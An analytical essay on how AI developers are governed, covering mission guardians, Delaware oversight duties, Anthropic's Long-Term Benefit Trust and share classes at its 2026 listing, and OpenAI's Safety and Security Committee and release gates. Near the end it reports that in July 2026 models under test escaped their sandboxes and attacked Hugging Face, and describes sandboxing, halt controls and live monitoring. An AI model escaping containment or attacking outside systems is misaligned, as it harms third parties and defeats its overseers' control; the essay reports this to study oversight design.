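Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), two legal scholars, argue in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* that asking corporate leaders to look after stakeholders would hurt the stakeholders too. Leaders would become less accountable to shareholders, and the economy would perform worse. People would also expect companies to protect stakeholders voluntarily, which would delay reforms that could actually protect them. This last claim is perhaps the most important for AI, because a legislator who trusts a developer's overseers to restrain it has less reason to pass a law. The claim is also very hard to test, since nobody can observe the laws that would have passed otherwise.

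### Guardians who choose their own successors

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School make a similar criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies raise money from investors and then let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to give up for the benefit of humanity. The guardians choose their own successors, and Fried and Reiter describe them as agents without principals. A company cannot design a reward that would make them pursue the mission well, because the mission is too open-ended to measure.

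Critics usually expect such guardians to give way to commercial pressure and do too little. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much and cause "double trouble" by harming investors and setting back their own mission.

They find only three companies where guardians can override investors for a mission sharply at odds with profit. The third is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Charitable bodies also control Hershey and Novo Nordisk, but these bodies want the companies to make money because the profits fund their charitable work. The Hershey trust supports a school, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation funds medical research.

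When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give the subsidiary a board of eleven directors, nine of whom elected one another and chose their own successors. The board was responsible for the social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. The board and Unilever kept their disputes private for two decades. According to the board, its objections persuaded Unilever in 2008 to keep a Vermont factory open.

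In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of its Israeli manufacturer, because the board objected to sales in the West Bank. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell securities of its parent company, Unilever. One was New York, whose fund held $111 million of Unilever's shares. Customers boycotted the company and the manufacturer sued. Unilever's market value, about $150 billion, quickly fell by almost $10 billion.

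That figure is a poor estimate of what the guardians cost. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that Unilever had released disappointing results around the same time, and a news report they cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices. They also note that Unilever's chief executive later resigned, but he had other troubles, including a failed attempt to buy a large consumer-health business.

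The harm to the mission is easier to establish. The directors' attempt to end ice cream sales in Israel and the territories led to a settlement in June 2022 in which Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell there. The directors sued Unilever, which settled in December by promising, among other things, two payments of $2.5 million to humanitarian and human rights organisations. They sued again in 2024. Unilever separated its ice cream business in 2025, and the new parent, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the new owner's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge these changes.

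Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Altman. When a senior manager objected that the directors could not have a duty to let the company die, one director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Altman kept his job after about 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave. Several of the researchers thought to care most about safety later left to start competing companies.

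They doubt that OpenAI's current directors will do anything similar soon. The company presumably chose them to behave differently, and competitors have caught up, so holding back OpenAI alone would achieve less. But they expect the risk to grow as directors and circumstances change, just as nobody in 2000 foresaw Ben & Jerry's dispute over Israel.

The paper considers Anthropic less exposed to a conflict that ruins investors, because a large enough majority of its stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. This "kill switch", as the paper calls it, also makes the trustees more likely to do too little. The paper predicts that few other companies will adopt guardians whom investors cannot remove. It also argues that guardians at one or two developers would bring the public little benefit, because other companies would take up the profitable projects those developers abandoned.

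Two cases are not much to generalise from, and both allow another interpretation. The guardians failed because Unilever in one case, and OpenAI's staff and investors in the other, had enough power to defeat them. Someone who favours guardians could conclude that they need more power. Ben & Jerry's directors had also taken up an issue that Fried and Reiter consider outside the company's historical mission, so a narrower mandate might have prevented the conflict. Fried and Reiter concede that OpenAI's directors may not have acted for safety reasons at all, and say they do not know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

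### How safety reaches a conventional board

A board with a purely commercial objective still has reasons to prevent harm. A company that injures people may have to compensate them, and a serious accident can drive away customers and staff. Directors who care about long-run value should therefore spend money on safety until another dollar would save less than a dollar in expected losses. They don't have to value safety for its own sake, so they can judge a safety team by the same standard as the rest of the business.

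Delaware law also requires directors to monitor whether the company is obeying the law. In the *Caremark* decision of 1996, a Delaware court held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings legal violations to their attention. Delaware's Supreme Court later specified that directors breach this duty if they fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Because a breach counts as disloyalty, the company's charter can't excuse directors from paying damages for it.

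For years, shareholders almost never won such cases. That began to change in 2019 with *Marchand v. Barnhill*, which concerned Blue Bell, another ice cream maker. Its products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the shareholder's complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers must report problems. Blue Bell argued that its managers dealt with food inspectors, but Delaware's Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream, and directors had to oversee it themselves. A Delaware court applied similar reasoning to Boeing's board in 2021.

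By analogy, the directors of a company that makes little besides AI models should receive regular reports on dangerous capabilities and failed tests, and the minutes should record their discussion. This would address one weakness of an ordinary board, that bad news may never reach it.

But the duty concerns the reporting system, not the decision that follows. A board that hears about a danger, considers it in good faith and releases the model anyway has probably complied. Delaware's courts have also been much more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring legal violations than business risks. In 2009, one court refused to let shareholders sue Citigroup's directors for failing to anticipate losses on subprime mortgages. Blue Bell, by contrast, had to follow detailed food safety rules. If few laws govern dangerous AI models, directors have few violations to look for, and the duty to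 monitor adds little.

### Conventional boards at large technology companies

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX develop AI without a mission guardian. Their boards have changed how they oversee harm mainly when a regulator or a lawsuit forced them to.

In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook, now Meta, $5 billion over privacy violations and required it to create an independent privacy committee on its board. Shareholders then sued current and former directors and executives to recover more than $8 billion in fines and other costs, partly for breaching their duty to monitor the company. The defendants settled on the second day of the trial, in July 2025. That same year, Alphabet settled a suit over its antitrust violations, agreeing to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to set up a separate board committee for risk and compliance.

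These cases show that the law can hold directors of very large companies accountable, though the process is slow. They concern privacy and competition, where regulators already had rules to enforce. On AI, Microsoft said in 2024 that a board committee oversees its responsible AI policies.

The Delaware duty does not bind every developer. Microsoft is a Washington corporation and SpaceX is a Texas one. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, for shareholders who want to sue directors on the company's behalf. Tesla set its minimum at 3% the same year. At a company worth $1 trillion, that is $30 billion of shares.

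Jensen's argument also relies on shareholders being able to replace managers who perform badly. At Microsoft, each share carries one vote and no one holds a majority. But Mark Zuckerberg has long controlled most of the votes at Meta through shares with extra votes, as Alphabet's two founders have at their company, and Musk has an even larger majority at SpaceX. An executive who can elect the board is free to pursue goals other than the company's value, whatever the directors' formal objective. Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX therefore lack the accountability that is supposed to justify a single goal.

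### Harm that a company cannot pay for

Liability makes a company careful only up to what it can lose. If a disaster with probability *p* would cause harm *H*, the company is worth *W*, and a court would hold it liable with probability *k*, its expected payment is

p·k·min(H, W).

Suppose a company worth $400 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $4 trillion of harm, and half of such cases would lead to liability. The expected harm is $4 billion, but the expected payment is only $200 million, because the company can pay no more than it is worth. Shareholders would rationally refuse to spend $300 million to remove the risk entirely. Even if a disaster were certain to wipe out the company, removing the risk would be worth only $400 million to them. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It is worst for the largest harms, and reputation does not solve it, because a company that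 loses its reputation still cannot lose more than its whole value.

Law can set limits before harm occurs, and AI statutes have begun to do so. But the technology changes within months, and legislators know much less about it than developers do. Fried and Reiter criticize guardians but accept that the government has limited ability to regulate AI, and that guardians inside a company could in theory help for that reason. Companies also influence the law. A board that pursues only long-run value has a reason to lobby against any restriction that costs its shareholders more than it saves them, so pursuing that objective can weaken the limits that are supposed to make it safe.

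Magill, Quinzii and Rochet (2015), in *A Theory of the Stakeholder Corporation*, show in a formal model that companies which maximise shareholder value invest too little in preventing certain risks. They suggest giving employees and consumers tradable rights in the company, and telling managers to maximise the combined value of these rights and the shares. In their model, the outcome is guaranteed to be efficient, meaning nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off, only if there is one firm and people are alike. AI has several competing developers, so the model supports the claim that companies underinvest in prevention more than it supports the proposed remedy. The remedy also gives no rights to people who neither work for the company nor buy from it.

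### What shareholders want

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales accept that directors should serve shareholders but deny that this means maximising profit. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), which *Amoral Drift* summarises, they argue that shareholders also care about the harm their company does. If shareholders could make up for that harm just as cheaply with their own money, the company could focus on profit and leave the remedy to them. Often they can't; not burning coal, for example, costs much less than cleaning the air afterwards. Withholding a dangerous model presumably also costs much less than repairing the harm after releasing its weights (the numbers that make it work), since nobody can recall the copies that others have made.

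Hart and Zingales also explain why the market may ignore these preferences, in a process they call amoral drift. A bidder might offer shareholders $10 a share more than the current price and plan to raise profits by dropping the company's safety precautions. A shareholder who would give up $30 a share to prevent the resulting harm would refuse if the decision were hers alone. But if her shares have a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the outcome, she may count the harm as only 3 cents a share, so she sells. If enough shareholders reason this way, the bid succeeds even though most of them dislike the result. Directors who want to keep their jobs may drop the precautions before anyone bids.

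They suggest that a founder who wants to prevent it could write the precautions into the charter, give some shares extra votes or create a board like that of a charitable foundation. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX already have controlling shareholders, who know that their votes make a difference. Whether this makes those companies safer depends on what those few people want, and the other shareholders cannot outvote them.

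## The case for directors who weigh all three goals

Zuckerberg and Musk choose their companies' directors and also own large parts of the companies. Anthropic has tried to separate control of the board from ownership. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, chooses most of the directors, and investors cannot vote those directors out at an annual meeting. The directors weigh capability, safety and revenue against one another in each decision.

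### Why leave the balance to directors

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that customers, workers and suppliers can protect themselves by negotiating terms with a company that reflect what they stand to lose. The general public has no contract with an AI developer, so it cannot demand compensation for the risks it bears. Anthropic expects ordinary corporate governance to serve the public worse as a company's effects on outsiders grow, and it thinks AI's effects could be larger than any before. Jensen would leave such harms to the government, but Anthropic says the technology is advancing too fast for laws and social norms to have caught up, so the company's own governance has to address them.

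Supporters say the same directors should also care about revenue because a developer without it soon has no influence over safety. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an October 2023 account by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the trust, says that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. A company that stopped selling could not afford to train the newest models, and its researchers would be looking for dangers in models that competitors had already surpassed. The sums involved make this plausible. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*, Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier, and by November its commitments had reached nearly $900 billion.

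A company can use this argument to justify almost any launch, because every launch brings in money that might pay for safety research later. The argument limits the company only if someone is willing to say that a particular launch would do more harm than the money could undo.

Supporters also doubt that anyone can write a rule in advance that suits every trade-off. In an invented case, a model fails a safety test just before launch, and the board can delay it for three months. If no competitor has a similar model, the delay prevents harm worth 5 and costs revenue worth 2, a net gain of 3. If a competitor with weaker safeguards is about to launch one, customers will go to that competitor. The delay then prevents harm worth 1 but loses revenue and influence worth 3, a net loss of 2. If the two situations are equally likely, a rule that always requires a delay produces an average gain of 0.5.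 Directors who can tell the situations apart would delay only in the first, for an average gain of 1.5.

Directors under commercial pressure will sometimes release the model when they should have waited. If they do so in a fraction *e* of the cases where they should wait, their average gain is 1.5 × (1 − *e*), which is still better than the rule unless *e* is above two-thirds. But if the harm in the first situation is 20 instead of 5, the rule gains 8 on average and the directors gain 9 × (1 − *e*), so the rule is better once they are wrong more than one time in nine. If the harm is 200, that threshold falls to one time in 99. The argument for judgement is therefore much stronger for ordinary trade-offs than for catastrophic ones.

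Anthropic tries to make such errors less likely through the way directors are chosen. Directors who owe their seats to disinterested trustees have less incentive to conclude that a launch is harmless than directors who owe them to investors. The trust also partly answers Jensen's complaint that nobody can tell whether a manager with several goals chose well. Trustees don't need a formula to ask directors for their reasons and replace those whose reasons are poor. But they would still have no measure of safety, and Fried and Reiter's objection that nobody supervises the trustees still applies.

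### The trust since 2021

Anthropic wrote an early version of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its first investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime the company had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. During a funding round in 2023, Anthropic created a class of stock, Class T, only for the trust and promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years.

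The trust could at first elect one of five directors, and it was to gain the right to elect a second and third as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with simple governance, but that outside checks matter more once its products affect many people. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter's reading of the final prospectus, the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026.

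Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is legally a purpose trust. Its trustees serve an aim, whereas most trustees manage property for particular beneficiaries, who can take them to court. The aim is the same as the company's, and the trustees have to ensure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects.

The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. They must first consult the company's directors and chief executive, and Zinner reports that they also notify the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, so she learns in advance who may join the trust that chooses most of the directors overseeing her, but she has no veto.

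### Five classes of shares

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent regulators a confidential draft prospectus, and published the full version on 26 October. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026) reports an offering of 980 million shares, with trading on Nasdaq set for 19 November.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of common stock, two of which consist of a single share each. The "general vote" in the table covers matters that go to stockholders as a whole, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose.

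| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Same as Class A |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
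| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Some of the largest investors therefore have no general votes, including Amazon, which Zinner says holds 14.6% of the stock, and Google, with 13.4%. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale alongside the listing. Five of the seven already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic.

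These suppliers can still influence the company through their contracts, which govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay its rent. Zinner cautions that having these rights does not mean any supplier has used them to apply pressure. The rights matter most when Anthropic is short of money, which it is not for now. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale, and $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after September 2026. A board with that much cash can postpone a product more easily than one that needs next quarter's sales to pay for its data centres.

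Anthropic's listing is also evidence on whether investors will fund a company that pursues several goals. Tirole's model predicts that they will hesitate if an overseer protecting other interests may block profitable products. Anthropic told buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any stockholder vote. It still sold more shares than the 825 million it had planned, at a price above its target range of $70 to $78.

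Investors in technology companies are used to weak voting rights. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with two classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. These figures suggest that investors will give up votes for growth. They don't prove that weak voting rights raise returns, since the founders of the most promising companies are best placed to insist on them. Nobody knows how investors would react if Anthropic's directors gave up a lot of growth for safety.

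### The seven directors

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the general vote elects three. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026), reported shortly before the listing who had elected which directors. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and earlier investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, the two members of the safety and risk committee.

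Neither the founders nor investors had therefore elected any director on that committee. Its members do not owe their seats to anyone who profits from a launch, as the theory behind the trust requires. But neither member made his career in AI research, so they depend on staff or outside advisers to interpret technical findings.

Jay Kreps resigned from the fourth trust seat in May 2026, and by early October the trustees had not replaced him. Although the trust held a majority of the board's seats, the vacancy left three directors from the trust and three from elsewhere. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive broke ties, provided that he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. The trust's three directors could therefore have lost a dispute over a launch date to the Amodeis and Razavi, only because the trustees had been slow to fill the seat.

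The trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a controlled company, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* explains. An arrangement meant to make the board more independent of management has thus helped an executive join the nominating committee.

### Replacing the chief executive

The board decides who runs Anthropic, so dismissing Dario Amodei would take four votes if all seven directors took part. The trust's directors could supply those votes on their own. If they refused, the trustees could replace them with directors who would dismiss him. The founders' 50.1% would not help him prevent this, because it carries no votes for the trust's seats.

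The trustees cannot instruct the directors to act. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, and they can change who sits on the board. But finding new directors during such a dispute might take weeks, and the launch that started it could be over by then.

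According to Zinner, filling one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. If the founders or another group hold that approval, the trustees can freely fill only three of the seven seats, which is not a majority. An empty seat would matter less in a vote to dismiss the chief executive than in a vote on a launch, because the chief executive would presumably have a conflict of interest and could not break the tie.

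OpenAI's directors also had the legal power to dismiss their chief executive in 2023, but staff forced them to back down by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat. They can also vote on certain issues, and their votes could matter if the founders fought back by trying to change the trust.

### Electing the other three directors

The founders decide who fills the remaining three seats. A separate company, the Founder LLC, holds their Class F share and gives each continuing founder one vote. Any four of the seven can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. The founders also vote their own Class A shares, so their majority is larger than that, and issuing more stock does not dilute it.

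Public investors can decide an election only when no majority of the founders agrees. The Class F votes then divide in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split evenly over a candidate who receives 60% of the Class A votes. The candidate also receives 60% of the Class F votes and wins.

The Class F share lapses once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days, so five founders would have to leave first. With three left, two people could direct a majority of the general vote, however few shares they still owned. KSL reports that once the share lapses, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Investors might then need several annual meetings to replace the directors they elect.

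Anthropic defends the founders' position in its filing by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). Power is at least more widely spread at Anthropic than at SpaceX, where one man holds it. The seven founders left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed together since, so the company has some reason to trust their commitment. But a group this close may also be slow to contradict its chief executive.

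The takeover problem that Hart and Zingales described is a good argument for the founders' votes. A bidder who planned to drop Anthropic's safety precautions could offer investors a high price and buy every share they own, but it would still lose the general vote to the founders and could not choose the trust's directors. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the structure makes an unwanted merger or takeover harder, which is a risk for them but one of the structure's main attractions for someone worried about safety.

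The founders do not meet the standard that supporters set for the trust, though, because they have a large financial stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 245 million Class A shares for each of them, including some options. Each founder's holding is worth about $20 billion at the offer price, although each has pledged to give away 80% of it. Two of the seven directors are founders, and the founders' votes now elect the third director outside the trust's control. Only the trustees are fully disinterested, so the case for Anthropic's structure depends on whether the trust can hold out against the founders when they disagree.

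### Changing or ending the trust's powers

Anthropic has never made the trust permanent. In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend it. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of stockholders could act without the trustees' consent, and the size of that majority was to rise as the trust's power grew.

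The third route caused most of the later disagreement. Loops found nothing in the company's pre-listing charter that would let other shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. The charter required the trust's own consent, and large majorities of several classes of stock, to convert the trust's stock into ordinary shares. Mowshowitz, who read the October prospectus, concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them. The two accounts are compatible because Mowshowitz was describing the structure that the listing created, in which employees hold their own class of stock.

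The exact threshold matters a great deal, but neither Anthropic's 2023 announcement nor its lawyers' account gave a percentage. How much protection a given percentage offers depends on which votes count towards it. A threshold that looks very high can be within reach of a group that starts with half the votes. Suppose, for illustration, that the general vote decided the matter and the founders' 50.1% counted. They would also need about half of the Class A votes to reach a 75% threshold, and about 70% of them to reach an 85% threshold.

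If employees must also agree, they are an important check on the founders, though perhaps not a very strong one. They may know more about the company's models than any investor, and some joined because they care about safety. But they work for the founders, and many own shares that would lose value if the trust blocked a major product.

Anthropic defends the override on the grounds that the trust is an experiment. The company wrote that new institutions are rarely right at the first attempt, and that it was not yet ready to hold this one up as an example for others. If the trustees became careless or began to pursue a cause of their own, as critics say Ben & Jerry's directors did, someone would need to be able to stop them. But the founders and employees are most likely to consider an override when the trust has just cost them a lot of money, and the same votes can remove the trustees whether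 they made a mistake or did what Anthropic created them to do.

Even if the trust lost its Class T share to someone with no commitment to the mission, KSL reports, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. But stockholders would then be the ones enforcing those provisions.

### What the trustees know

The first five trustees included two with a close connection to AI risk. Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems follow their developers' intentions, and Jason Matheny ran RAND, a policy research organisation. Neither remains. Lichtenberg lists four trustees in October 2026:

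- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

The fifth seat was vacant. Mowshowitz's verdict is that the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body.

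Anthropic says it wants expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise among its trustees, but does not expect them to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Their task is to choose good directors and to think about extreme events, for example by ensuring that the company's leaders have a reason to test for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. On this view, a trustee needs to be a good judge of people more than of AI models, and Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, has more experience of rare disasters than most AI researchers.

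That answer is reasonable for the choice of directors but works less well for information. The trustees have a right to request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, though the company may withhold some material, such as customers' confidential data. They also receive notice before certain major steps. Loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and selling a majority of the shares. A trustee who has worked on dangerous capabilities would know which test results to ask for and would notice if a summary left out the important one. The trustees could easily meet this objection by filling the vacancy with such a person.

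### Enforcing the duty to balance

A director of a public benefit corporation must balance three interests, but courts have little power to correct that balance. Delaware's statute protects a director whose decision was informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Under the statute, directors also owe no duty to a member of the public merely because that person has an interest in the company's public benefit. Someone harmed by a model may be able to sue the company for compensation, but cannot sue its directors for giving safety too little weight.

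Stockholders can sue over the balance if they own enough shares. At the offer price, the $2 million minimum for a listed company is about 24,100 Anthropic shares, which many investment funds could easily afford. But few would want to pay for a lawsuit to make the company more cautious and probably less profitable. The trust would be a more natural plaintiff, but its single share has no economic rights and presumably would not meet the minimum. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic has given its Public Benefit Fund a non-voting stake of roughly 5%. That is far above the minimum, although a fund that the company set up seems unlikely to sue its directors.

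An investor who wanted less caution would not find it much easier to win a lawsuit against the directors. Anthropic warned buyers in its prospectus that its mission could cost them money, so they can hardly claim that a costly delay surprised them. The business judgment rule would probably also protect the directors.

Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that public benefit status permits directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it, and gave this as its reason for creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees can remove a director for striking the wrong balance without having to prove anything in court.

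## The case for deciding safety first, in a separate committee

Anthropic's directors weigh safety against revenue in each decision, whereas OpenAI's must leave stockholders' interests out of safety decisions. A separate committee at OpenAI can also stop a release.

Supporters of this approach want a model to meet safety requirements before anyone considers the revenue it could bring in. Regulators treat medicines roughly this way. A drug company cannot make up for a missing clinical trial by showing how many patients want to buy the drug.

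One argument for deciding safety first is that a company can recover from needless caution. It loses sales, and may lose some customers for good, if it holds back a safe model for two months. But no later profit will make up for releasing a model that helps someone start an epidemic.

Making safety a condition of release also shifts the burden of proof. When a board weighs costs and benefits, the company releases the model unless someone makes a convincing case that it is dangerous. The people best placed to make that case built the model and usually want to launch it, so they have little reason to look hard for evidence of danger. Under a release gate, the company holds the model back until someone makes a convincing case that it is safe, which gives the same people a strong reason to gather the evidence.

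The reason for a separate committee is that somebody has to judge that evidence without commercial pressure. An executive responsible for both revenue and safety feels the cost of a delay within weeks, while committee members with no other task never have to explain a poor quarter.

### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it is based, reviewed the plan. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". OpenAI then agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. In October 2025, both officials dropped their objections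 in return for commitments from OpenAI.

The California Attorney General (2025) recorded these commitments in a memorandum that OpenAI signed. Under it, the company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same restriction applies to members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in all their committee work. For these decisions only, the charter suspends the usual balancing of interests in a public benefit corporation.

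OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. A director who considers only this mission can still weigh more than safety. She could argue that a delay would keep a useful medical tool from patients, or even that OpenAI cannot carry out its mission without revenue. Under the rule, she may not object that a delay would hurt stockholders, but she could make nearly the same point in other words.

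The committee is older than the restructuring. OpenAI created it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. By February 2025 it could delay a major release until the company had dealt with its safety concerns, as OpenAI (2025) explained in an update on its voluntary commitments. The 2025 terms therefore preserved a power that the committee already had, and made it harder to remove:

- The SSC belongs to the nonprofit, and OpenAI may not move it to the company.
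- A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require precautions, and can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- OpenAI must notify the California Attorney General before it makes any material change to the committee's authority, although the memorandum does not let him veto the change.

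The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has held the post since before the restructuring. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information its directors regularly receive.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, also holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and lets it remove them. If the directors ignored the committee, the Foundation could replace all of them, whereas Anthropic's trust elects only four of that company's seven directors. OpenAI also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its business or, in most cases, create new shares that vote on directors.

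The Foundation may decide on its own to give up its Class N shares. It must give the California Attorney General 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or to a charter amendment that weakens the rights of those shares. A stock-market listing would be an obvious occasion for such an amendment, since new investors may ask for a say in who runs the company.

### A model's path to release

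OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement from November 2026, covers three stages in a model's life: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

During research, OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. It rebuilt these after July 2026, when models under test escaped and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Frontier models now train without live internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the policy. A central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

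OpenAI also wants written evidence at this stage. In September 2026 it proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that engineers find hard to predict. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but their machines are more predictable.

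Internal deployment begins when OpenAI's staff start to use the model. They can give it more access to the internet and to the company's messages, code and internal systems, so an error or a misaligned action can do more damage. Isolation now protects the company less, so OpenAI relies more on the model behaving as intended, on restrictions built into the surrounding systems and on live monitoring.

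Once a model goes to customers, OpenAI has to guard against deliberate misuse as well as the model's own failures. Its April 2025 policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets two thresholds. The company does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, the company must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

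The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Senior management approves or rejects the recommendation, and the committee oversees the decision. The November policy allows, but does not require, decisions to advance a model to go to the advisory group. The committee therefore sees a model after two layers of managers, who have usually made up their minds by then.

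The committee's authority covers development as well as deployment, but the memorandum spells out its power to halt only for releases. The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, before any release decision. A committee that waits for the final review can prevent harm to customers, but it would act too late to prevent accidents of this kind.

### Weighing the figures or demanding evidence

The difference between weighing and a gate is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose an invented company has a model ready for launch. A two-month delay would cost $5 billion and would remove the risk that the model causes a disaster, which would cost $1,000 billion. If the probability of disaster is *p*, the delay is worthwhile when

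p × 1,000 > 5,

which means when *p* is above 0.5%.

Suppose the true risk is 1%. Releasing the model now has an expected cost of $10 billion, so the company should wait. But the directors don't know the true risk, so they ask the team that built the model. The team's members earn rewards for launching it, and they report a risk of 0.3%.

The team could have reached this estimate without lying, because it depends on a series of judgements, such as how many people would try to misuse the model and how often the safeguards would stop them. If the team makes three such judgements and each lowers the estimate by a third, 1% becomes 0.3%.

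The board multiplies 0.3% by $1,000 billion and gets $3 billion. That is less than the $5 billion cost of waiting, so it releases the model. The procedure is sensible, but releasing the model is $5 billion worse on average than delaying it.

Now suppose the company has a rule that it may not release a model with dangerous abilities until people who gain nothing from the launch have tested its safeguards. The team's figure of 0.3% would not meet this condition, and neither would 0.03%.

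A suspicious board could reach the same decision by weighing. Suppose the directors think there is a probability *b* that the true risk is 1%, and that otherwise the team is right. Their own estimate is then

0.3% × (1 − b) + 1% × b,

which is above 0.5% once *b* exceeds two-sevenths, or about 29%. Directors who thought there was a one-in-three chance of such an error should wait. But they would have to tell colleagues that they don't trust the figure, and do so again at every launch. A gate spares them this, because the request for independent evidence is routine and accuses nobody.

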